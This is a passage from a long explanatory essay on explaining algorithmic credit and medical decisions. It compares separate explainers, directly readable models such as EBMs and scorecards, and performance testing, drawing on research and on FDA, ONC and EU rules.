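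They would give each person several counterfactuals, for favourable and unfavourable decisions alike, whether or not a human took part. They also suggest that a company could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. Without that promise, an applicant might spend a year paying down credit cards only to find that the lender had changed its model.

Outsiders could check any of this only if the company computed the counterfactuals at the time of the decision or kept a copy of the model as it was then. Wachter and colleagues propose "auditing APIs", interfaces through which individuals or a trusted third party could request counterfactuals or compute their own. They would limit how many counterfactuals companies have to disclose, to protect trade secrets and make the system harder to game. That limit makes sense for applicants but would severely hamper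 an auditor, who has to run many cases.

They argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to have an individual decision explained, which the Dun & Bradstreet judgment later contradicted. But the court also suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, which is close to what they proposed. They never claimed that counterfactuals were sufficient for every purpose, and they say that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias.

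### Keeping the more accurate model

If regulators required models that people can read, some lenders would have to give up their most accurate model. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study when that would be worthwhile, using a model in which a regulator oversees a lender with different aims and sees only a simplified description of the lender's algorithm. They prove that restricting the lender to fully transparent algorithms can be best only if the regulator's ideal algorithm is easier to describe in simple terms than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want. In practice, this usually means that the two disagree a lot or that simple algorithms predict almost as well as complex ones.

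They then tested the idea on credit bureau data, using a model with over 500 inputs trained on more than 200,000 borrowers. In one version, the regulator wanted similar approval rates for minority and non-minority applicants but could see only a linear summary of the model based on a few inputs. The lender had to choose a model whose summary the regulator would accept.

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates |
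|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 points |
| Simple, transparent model only | 3.5 points |
| Complex model, with a summary of its average behaviour | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, with a summary aimed at group differences | Close to zero |

The simple model also predicted default considerably worse, so on these data it was worse for both the lender and the regulator. The study is good evidence that a regulator can control a model it can't read. It is weaker evidence about the letters applicants receive, because its explanation describes the whole model to a regulator and doesn't tell any applicant why they were refused. The study also assumes that the regulator gets a true summary, which is a strong assumption if the lender runs the explainer.

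The difference between the last two rows matters for any rule that requires explainers. Most explainers are designed to preserve as much information as possible about a model's behaviour, but Blattner and colleagues find that this is generally inefficient for oversight. A regulator must decide what it is worried about before it can specify a good explainer. An explainer ideal for finding racial disparities may be useless to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

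### One explainer for many lenders

An explainer that needs only a model's inputs and outputs can run on a scorecard, a set of decision trees or a neural network. A regulator could therefore specify one explainer, including its baseline, for every lender. American lenders can now choose between two averages as the baseline, and their choice sometimes changes the main reason an applicant is given. A single specified baseline would remove that choice. Each letter could also record which version of the explainer was used, so that if a fault were later found in that version, the lender would know which applicants to write to again.

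Each lender would still have to test the explainer on its own model. A regulator that only wanted to standardise the baseline could do so for scorecards now, without requiring new software.

Supporters can also point out that lenders who use scorecards already compute the reasons for a decision in a separate step, comparing the applicant's points with an average after the model has produced the total. This precedent is limited, because anyone with the points table and the averages can redo that subtraction by hand, whereas checking an explainer on a complex model requires running the model.

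Finally, someone other than the lender could run the explainer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect that treating it as a distinct system would create opportunities for industries that specialise in explanation. If a specialist firm wrote a lender's explanations, someone else would still have to audit them, just as a company's accounts are checked by auditors who did not prepare them.

### How well people explain their own decisions

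People also give reasons after the fact, and these are often wrong. Nisbett and Wilson collected much of the classic evidence in *Telling more than we can know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

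In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon". This doubled, from 10% to 20%, how often they later gave related answers, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Nearly all of them remembered the word pairs, but they explained their answers in other ways, such as by saying that their mother used Tide. Nisbett and Wilson admit to choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, so these results don't show how often people are wrong in general.

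Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter used a card trick three times per person to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when counting those they mentioned afterwards. Their explanations for choices they had not made were as confident and detailed as those for choices they had made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had.

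The participants may have noticed more than they admitted. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two similar computer experiments with 64 people that measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant reported one, and some participants later said they had noticed swaps and kept quiet. This supports human self-knowledge, but it doesn't make human explanations more trustworthy, because someone who notices the swap and defends the choice anyway is giving reasons they know to be false.

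People sometimes do much better at explaining decisions that weigh several factors, which are closer to lending. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine respects, then say how much weight they had given each. On average, the stated weights correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Parents choosing schools did worse in one study in *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), where the importance they said they gave each factor had an average correlation of 0.39 with its actual weight. Their stated weights would have led to a different school in 16% of choices, so their accounts were slightly less reliable than the stand-in model with 90% fidelity that Rudin finds unacceptable.

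*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends AI explanations by comparing them with those of human experts. It argues that if bias were enough to discredit AI explanations, it would also discredit experts' explanations, which few people want to give up. It proposes keeping both kinds but setting limits on them and testing them against evidence.

That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify holding humans and models to the same standard. We put up with unreliable human reasons partly because we can't check them. Nisbett and Wilson needed dozens of people to detect the effect of an item's position on people's choices, and could not say which individuals it had swayed. With a model, an examiner can change one input, run the same case again and see whether the stated reason holds. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend a similar standard for humans and AI for now, though they note that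 AI decisions are reproducible and free from social pressure. If a model's stated reason is easy to check, there is little excuse for not checking it before sending it.

A separate explainer is more like an onlooker explaining someone else's choice than a person explaining their own, so the comparison also tends to be with the wrong person. Morris and colleagues tested onlookers too, showing them all of another participant's choices and paying them for accuracy. The onlookers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. Unlike those onlookers, an explainer can put new cases to the decision model, which is a large advantage. A language model that writes reasons from the applicant's file without running the decision model lacks that advantage.

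### A different procedure or a different party

A "separate" explanation can come from a different procedure or from a different party. The Wells Fargo method is a different procedure run by the same bank. An outside firm that recalculated a lender's scorecard would be a different party using the same procedure. Some arguments for separate explanations support only one of these kinds of separation.

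| Argument | Needs a different procedure? | Needs a different party? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants get reasons they can use | Only if the model is too complex to read | No |
| The lender keeps its most accurate model | Yes, if that model is complex | No |
| Regulators can test and version the explainer | Yes | No, though a lender has little reason to look hard for its own faults |
| All lenders explain in the same way | No, a common baseline is enough for scorecards | Only to set the standard |
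| The lender's interests don't shape the reasons | No | Yes |

Most of the case therefore supports using a different procedure to produce explanations, and it depends on the decision model being complex. If a readable model predicts just as well, the first two arguments no longer support requiring one. The argument from independence still holds, but it supports giving outsiders access to the decision model, whatever kind of model it is. A law that only required a separate explainer would let the lender build the explainer, choose its baseline and test it in private.

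Dividing the work between companies can make it less clear who must explain a decision. In the SCHUFA case, the split between scoring agency and lender nearly left nobody with a duty to explain the score. An outside explanation firm would add a third company, so a rule requiring one would also have to specify who is accountable to the applicant when the reasons are wrong.

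## The case for requiring models that can be read directly

The case for separate explainers depends mostly on the decision model being too complex to read. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions rarely need such a complex model. She thinks people can't rely on explanations of opaque models, or "black boxes". Most of the dispute is about her further claim that lenders, courts and hospitals would lose little or no accuracy by giving those models up.

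### Does a separate explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model. If a lender needs an opaque model, then any readable substitute must be wrong about at least one applicant. She concludes that people can't trust any such explanation, and therefore can't trust the model either.

But a stand-in that is wrong about somebody may still be reliable for a given applicant, because it may go wrong only for people with very different files. The test that Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose would show whether it is reliable in that applicant's case.

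An explanation can also claim much less than a stand-in does. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which Rudin co-wrote, describes "summary-explanations", which work on any model. For one applicant whom the paper's model rated high-risk, the software found a short rule that also covered 700 earlier cases, all of which the model had rated high-risk too. The software accepts only rules without exceptions among past cases, so the summary can't contradict the model's past ratings. But it still doesn't give the reason for a rating. If everyone with a short credit history had also missed payments, the rule could cite the short history when the model might have marked them all down for the missed payments. Chen and colleagues say that the rules show patterns in the predictions and do not explain the calculation.

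Rudin's argument shows that somebody has to check separate explanations for each applicant, not that such explanations are useless. A readable model doesn't need this check because no second system generates the explanations.

Readable models also let users see which factors a score leaves out and how errors in the data affect it. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score omits it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, and nobody can see which errors matter.

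COMPAS also shows that a readable model can be kept secret. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could interpret it if the company published it. A law would therefore also have to require that somebody outside the company see the model, because requiring only a readable form would leave an applicant with the same letter as before.

### Reading a reason off the model

An algorithm can now design a scorecard. Rudin shows one for predicting rearrest within three years, with five items that each add or subtract one point. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. Finding the best whole-number point values is a hard computation, but it takes only minutes if there aren't too many inputs.

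A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The first one that fits a case determines the prediction and is the reason for it. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

For credit, Rudin suggests a set of refusal rules, any one of which is enough to refuse an applicant. The set could contain hundreds of rules and still produce a short explanation, because the lender has to show only the rule that the applicant met. An applicant who met several would need to hear about all of them, since any one that still applied would lead to refusal. The rule "refuse anyone with both problems", from the earlier loan example, is of this kind, and it shows that both problems were needed for the refusal.

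Additive models extend the scorecard. Each input has its own table or curve, and the model looks up the applicant's value in each one and adds the results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the best-known kind, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed. An EBM learns its tables by going round the inputs many times, each time making a small correction to one table. It then adds tables for selected pairs of inputs. Its prediction is

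$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where *p* is the risk of default, *b* is a starting value, $f_i$ is the table for input *i* and $f_{ij}$ is the table for a pair. The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment.

The earlier loan model fits this form exactly, with one pair table. For the refused applicant, the sum runs as follows.

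| Entry | Log-odds | Running total | Risk at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.94 | −2.94 | 5% |
| Short credit history | +1.21 | −1.73 | 15% |
| High card balances | +0.75 | −0.98 | 27% |
| Both together | +0.58 | −0.40 | 40% |

The short history is the largest single reason, followed by the balances. Anyone with the tables can redo the sum by hand, as with a scorecard. The lender still has to choose which applicant to start from and, if it must list single factors, how to split the 0.58 that belongs to neither problem alone.

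### How much accuracy readable models lose

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why she expects the loss in accuracy to be small. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on things that aren't in any file, such as a future illness. When data is this noisy, many different models do about equally well, and the larger that group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. She limits the argument to noisy problems. Recognizing a chair in a picture isn't one, because the right answer doesn't depend on chance, and she accepts that very complex networks dominate in vision and language.

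Her early evidence came from criminal justice and credit. The three-rule list above had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque credit model and explain it. Chen and colleagues entered an additive model instead. On about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, it was 73.8% accurate, compared with 73.2% for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

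*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes another entry that consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, while the best models reached about 74%. But lenders need more than accurate yes-or-no decisions. Chen and colleagues tested the rule-learning method behind that entry and measured its AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random repayer. Guessing scores 0.5, the rules scored 0.621, and the additive model scored 0.806. The two rules would be nearly useless to a lender that sets interest rates according to risk.

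Some readable models do much worse than others, so a fair test of Rudin's claim has to use the best ones available. In *XNNTab* (2025), plain logistic regression, the usual method behind traditional scorecards, scored 0.358 out of 1 on a dataset where XGBoost scored 0.974, but on another the gap was only 0.033. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 credit-scoring methods in which combined models gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC.

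EBMs do well in some recent tests. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared them with tree-based methods on 24 real datasets from credit, marketing, health and pricing. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an EBM against nine alternatives, including the pretrained model TabICL. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

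Pretrained tabular models are the main change since Rudin first made her case. Developers train them on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A lender then supplies its past cases and a new applicant's file, and the model makes a prediction without further training. Each prediction can depend on all of those past cases, so there is no table of points to read.

In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets, two of them proprietary. The pretrained TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, at 0.764, and the best tree-based method, CatBoost, averaged 0.750. They did not test an EBM. In a side experiment on six of the datasets, they compared TabPFN-3 with logistic regression, using default settings.

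| Data | Best readable model tested (AUC) | Best opaque model tested (AUC) | Loss from using the readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO contest | Additive model, 0.806 | XGBoost, 0.800 | None |
| 24 real datasets | EBM, 0.9080 | LightGBM, 0.9094 | 0.0014 |
| Cardiovascular screening | EBM, 0.8430 | TabICL, 0.8440 | 0.0010 |
| Six loan-default datasets, 15% defaulting | Logistic regression, 0.716 | TabPFN-3, 0.783 | 0.067 |

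The last row probably overstates how much performance is lost by using a readable model, because CatBoost scored 0.770 in the same experiment and EBMs usually come much closer to tree-based methods than logistic regression does. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, which AUC does not measure. Logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A lender would have to correct TabPFN-3's estimates before using them to set prices or reserves.

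EBMs do less well on *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, where a tuned EBM had an Elo rating of 1292 against 1532 for LightGBM. Under the usual Elo formula, LightGBM would beat the EBM on about four datasets in five, though many of those wins may be narrow. On average, the best method on each dataset had 14.4% less error than the EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM, which makes the EBM's error roughly 7% larger than LightGBM's. If LightGBM had an AUC of 0.80 on some loan data, an EBM with 7% more error would have an AUC of about 0.786.

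The leading methods have since moved further ahead. *TabAbax* (2026) reports November 2026 standings for 99 methods, in which the pretrained Kumo-Tabular won 94.6% of its comparisons with the others.

On this evidence, a good additive model's AUC is usually between 0 and about 0.015 lower than that of tree-based methods. The gap with the newest pretrained models may be larger, but none of these studies measures it on loan data. Complex networks have now slightly improved default prediction, although Rudin wrote in 2025 that they hadn't made a dent in many noisy problems "because they can't".

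Readable models also make it easier to find errors in the data, a benefit that benchmarks on fixed datasets don't measure. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Engineers who could read the model then found errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved predictions more than any change of method did. A large lender with well-kept data might gain less from readable models in this way.

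### Images, text and agents

Scorecards, rules and additive models need inputs that are meaningful on their own, which single pixels are not. For images, Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. Such a network might identify a sparrow because its throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. However, they are only partly readable, because a person can see which two throats the network matched but not why it scored them as similar.

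To handle free text such as a business plan, a lender could have a language model turn it into a few named facts and then apply a scorecard to them. Only the scoring would be readable. If the language model mistook seasonal income for unstable income, the scorecard would give "unstable income" as the reason. That would correctly explain the score, but it would be false about the applicant.

AI agents are even harder to replace with readable models, because an agent may look up different information for each applicant, so there is no fixed set of inputs to build tables for. None of the comparisons above tested a readable substitute for an agent. A rule requiring readable models would in practice stop lenders from letting agents make these decisions, even if agents were more accurate.

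### Objections to a requirement

Some models that count as interpretable are too big to read. Krishnamoorthy counted the parts a reviewer would have to inspect and found that EBMs averaged 2,278 table cells on the real datasets, more than the 1,674 end points in XGBoost's trees, though he warns that a cell and an end point aren't equivalent. Explaining one decision takes only one cell from each table, so a reviewer would look at 23 entries for an applicant with 23 inputs, plus any for pairs of inputs, but at over 500 for a model with 500 inputs.

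Related inputs make this worse. Suppose three measures of card use each add 0.3 to an applicant's log-odds and a short credit history adds 0.5. The short credit history ranks first, even though card use adds 0.9 in total. Explainers also have trouble with correlated inputs. Chen and colleagues address this by sorting their 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and the age of accounts. Each group produces a risk score, and the model combines the ten scores. The lender can then name the most important groups first and the main factors within them. Someone has to choose the groups, but they are part of the model and visible to everyone.

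A lender could also use a much smaller model. Krishnamoorthy tested three compact rule-based methods that averaged 133 to 140 parts each. Their average AUC was 0.898 to 0.900, compared with 0.908 for EBMs. Using a model small enough to read in full therefore lowers AUC by about another 0.008 to 0.010, several times the EBM's shortfall against LightGBM on the same data.

A second objection follows from Rudin's own theory. If many models are equally accurate, they may give different reasons for refusing the same person. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that such models can differ dramatically in which inputs matter and in their predictions for individuals. One readable model might refuse an applicant for a short credit history while another, just as accurate, approves the loan. Rudin regards this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model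 that makes the most sense to them.

That reply works for a hospital choosing a risk score for its own doctors. It is less reassuring for a loan applicant, because a lender could choose whichever model gave the least embarrassing reasons. Those reasons would still be true of the model that made the decision, as American credit law requires. Choosing an opaque model is just as arbitrary, and an explainer would not reveal that. The objection therefore supports making lenders record why they chose a model, but it does not favour opaque models over readable ones.

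The third objection is that a ban would affect tools lenders already rely on. Baesens and colleagues call tree-based models, often paired with an explainer, the standard solution for accurate credit scoring. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) finds that credit-scoring research increasingly combines such models with SHAP. Rudin admits that many organisations have nobody trained to build good interpretable models, and that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies out of useful work. The tools' popularity doesn't show that they are necessary, since entrants in the FICO contest were told to build opaque models that turned out to have no advantage. But lenders would still need time to retrain staff and revalidate their models.

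### Who should have to prove it

Rudin would ban opaque models only for certain high-stakes decisions, and only where an interpretable model performs equally well. The organisation would have to show that none does. Her milder proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular went some way in this direction by telling lenders to change models if they couldn't validate their explanations, but Rudin's ban would apply even to a lender whose explainer worked.

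No lender can prove that a good readable model does not exist. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes even proving that one does exist as hard in practice, and finding it as potentially harder. A workable rule would therefore have to require a serious search rather than proof. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for yes-or-no predictions such as whether a borrower will default. A lender that tried only one type would therefore have shown very little about whether another would work.

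A lender that wants to keep its opaque model also has a reason not to search hard for a readable one. Rudin complains that researchers tune their own methods carefully and neglect the ones they compare them against, and a lender would face the same temptation with more money at stake. An examiner would need to see how much effort went into each model, or have someone else build the readable one with the lender's data.

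The rule also has to define "about as well". A good example is the cardiovascular study, which set a margin of 0.005 in AUC in advance and then showed that the EBM fell within it against every competitor. With the same margin, Krishnamoorthy's average results would favour requiring an EBM in place of LightGBM. They would not settle the matter for TabPFN-3, which beat CatBoost by 0.014 on the loan data. That gap exceeds the margin, so a lender could still use TabPFN-3 if the readable model only matched CatBoost.

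Any such finding would need an expiry date, because both kinds of model keep improving. It should also be based on data from the lender's own applicants, since averages over public datasets can hide large differences between portfolios. A lender that passed the test could use its opaque model, but would then need a separate explanation that somebody could check.

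## Medical device rules and the case for testing performance instead

Rudin and the supporters of separate explainers disagree about how a lender should produce its reasons, but they agree that it must produce some. Medical regulators mostly ask instead for evidence that a device works and information about how its maker built and tested it. They rarely ask why it gave a particular output. Some philosophers, lawyers and doctors argue that this approach is better.

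### When reviewable software escapes regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and it must support a professional's decision. It must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

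The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it last reissued on 29 January 2026. Software that reads X-rays always remains a device, however well it explains its results. So does software for urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, includes a program that predicts heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would not regulate this program as described, but would if it predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours.

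Most of the information the FDA recommends providing to meet the fourth condition is the same for every patient, even though the condition sounds like a demand for reasons. The developer should state who the software is for, what inputs it needs, what general method and data it is based on, and how it performed in clinical studies. The only recommendation about the individual output is that the software show relevant information about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values. The FDA adds that it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to a treatment guideline. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, an insurer's commentary, notes that the 2022 version called for a detailed description of the algorithm's logic, whereas a general description is now enough.

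A clinician can check a guideline match by reading the guideline. A neural network has no guideline to match, so its developer might show a ranked list of inputs from an explainer. The FDA does not recommend that the developer test whether this list accurately reflects how the network reached its output. Its guidance says some developers may need usability testing, but this would show only whether clinicians understand the list.

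The exemption therefore lets a developer provide an explanation instead of showing the FDA that its software is safe and effective. That is reasonable for a program that looks up drug interactions, because a clinician can look them up too. But if a complex model qualified because of an untested explainer, the clinician would have neither proof that the model works nor a reliable account of its recommendation.

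### Facts about the software

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI software that remains a device, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list, for guidance it will publish as resources allow. The agency is also still deciding how to treat generative AI, and Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, reports that it published a discussion paper in August.

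The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, agreed on the principles in the MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). The FDA's announcement, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes effective transparency as telling everyone who deals with a device, including patients and payers, whatever could affect risks and outcomes. The principles include the device's logic among the information to share only when it is available.

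Many predictive tools reach doctors through electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies this software, which supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals (HHS, 2023). Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, such as who funded it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label. It describes the tool in general and has no information about an individual patient's score.

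That duty is about to end. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC has removed both the list and the requirement that developers manage the tools' risks, effective 28 December 2026. Reed Smith, a law firm, says in its note on the proposal, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) adds that clinicians rarely opened the list, and that ONC considers algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

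Most commenters opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the list's actual users were the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety. ONC is also relying on the FDA, whose device review doesn't cover many of the tools inside health records. A hospital that buys one of these tools will need a contract that requires the vendor to disclose the facts.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to support their claims with clinical evidence. The AI Act will add duties for AI devices that need approval from an outside body, but these do not apply yet. Makers of those devices will have to provide instructions that cover the device's accuracy and help users interpret its output, and describe any features that help explain an output. The AI Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers emergency triage systems but not most diagnostic devices.

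| Rule or guidance | Reasons for one output | Facts about the software | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Partly, through information about the patient | Yes | Law in force, guidance not binding |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Not as a general requirement | Yes | Draft |
| US, Canadian and UK principles | Only where the logic is available | Yes | Voluntary |
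| US health-records rule | No | Yes, 31 items | Ends on 28 December |
| EU AI Act duties for device makers | Only if the device has such a feature | Yes | Not yet applicable |

### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still don't fully understand why lithium steadies mood. London (2019), a philosopher, uses these examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* to argue that medicine often lacks reliable knowledge of causes, so doctors are right to trust a treatment when careful studies show that it works. By the same reasoning, they can trust a model that has been tested this way, and insisting on a less accurate model because it is easier to explain could harm patients.

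Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs that suppressed them. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported a trial of two such drugs. Of the 755 patients who took one, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The reasoning was sound up to a point, since the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but only a count of deaths could show that the drugs were dangerous.

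In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that a doctor who follows a separate explainer's rationale may wrongly feel that they understand an opaque model. The explanations can also differ a lot between similar patients. Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus on whether a device is safe and effective, using clinical trials where appropriate, and on how people use it in practice. They don't object to models that are readable from the start.

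Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a more practical objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care*. Suppose software reports pneumonia and highlights part of a lung. The highlighted area may contain signs of pneumonia, but it also contains ribs, blood vessels and anything else in that part of the image. The doctor has to guess which of these affected the result, and will tend to assume it was what a doctor would have looked at. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing on many patients instead. They still consider explanations useful to developers and auditors studying a model's general behaviour.

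Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) tested performance this way in a Swedish trial, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. They randomly assigned about 80,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists in the usual way. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers doesn't prove that more women will survive, since some of those cancers might never have caused harm. But the result is far more useful to a hospital than an explanation of how the AI read any one mammogram, and it would hold even if nobody could explain how the software works.

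### Whether heat maps show what the model used

The highlighting that Ghassemi and colleagues criticise is called a heat map or saliency map. The simplest kind measures how much the model's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter:

$$M_p(x)=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

Here *f(x)* is the score for a disease in image *x*, and $x_p$ is the brightness of pixel *p*. Another popular method, Grad-CAM, works with larger regions. It takes the patterns that a late layer of the network detects, weights each one by its effect on the score, and highlights where the most important ones appear.

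Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map after each step. A map that shows what the network learned should change beyond recognition as that learning is lost. The simple maps and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps after the upper layers became random.

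Adebayo and colleagues also pointed out that some maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. This helps explain why such maps look convincing, because they follow the same shapes in the picture that a doctor naturally looks at.

Passing the test shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that the map is correct. A map that fails may still have some value. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the layers nearest the image keep their training until late in the randomization and still respond to the same patterns, so the maps from before and after should be expected to look somewhat alike.

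The problem also occurs with medical images. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods on chest X-rays, and every method failed at least one test. Five failed the random-weights test on models that detect a collapsed lung, and two failed it on models that detect pneumonia. The paper also scored how well each method's maps picked out the diseased area, with 1 as a perfect score. For collapsed lungs, the maps scored between 0.02 and 0.22, while a network trained to outline the diseased area scored 0.40.

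In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten conditions on a set of X-rays to provide the correct answers. Three other radiologists then marked the same images, and the researchers measured how closely their marks and the heat maps matched those answers. One measure was the area two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, which are also the ones a doctor would most want help finding.

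These comparisons show that heat maps locate disease poorly, but they are weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful to the model. If a model detects a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map should highlight the tube and would therefore score badly against a radiologist's outline of the lung.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty in *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* by comparing each map with the model's own output. They made subtle changes to chest X-rays and checked whether the map changed when the prediction did. Across seven methods, the correlation between changes in the map and changes in the prediction never exceeded 0.25. They then altered images so that the AUC of a commercial vendor's prototype fell by 8.6% but its heat maps were unaffected. A radiologist relying on those maps would not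 have known that the predictions had got worse.

### What performance tests can miss

A device that works well on average may work badly for a particular patient. Suppose 2% of patients have a rare condition, and the device gives the right answer for 60% of them and 96% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 95.3%, so the rare group lowers the average by less than one percentage point. A test on 500 patients would include about ten people with the condition. If the device were right about six of them, its true accuracy for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

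In practice, the tests are often weaker than the comparison with drugs suggests. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu, Wu and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. The makers of 126 of them had tested their devices only on past data. Only 17 summaries mentioned performance in different demographic groups. A regulator that dropped explanations in favour of evidence like this would replace one weak safeguard with another.

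A heat map might show a doctor which part of a scan mattered, but not how often the device is wrong about people like the patient. Larger tests that deliberately include more people from small groups would help with that, as would a warning when a patient differs from everyone in the test.

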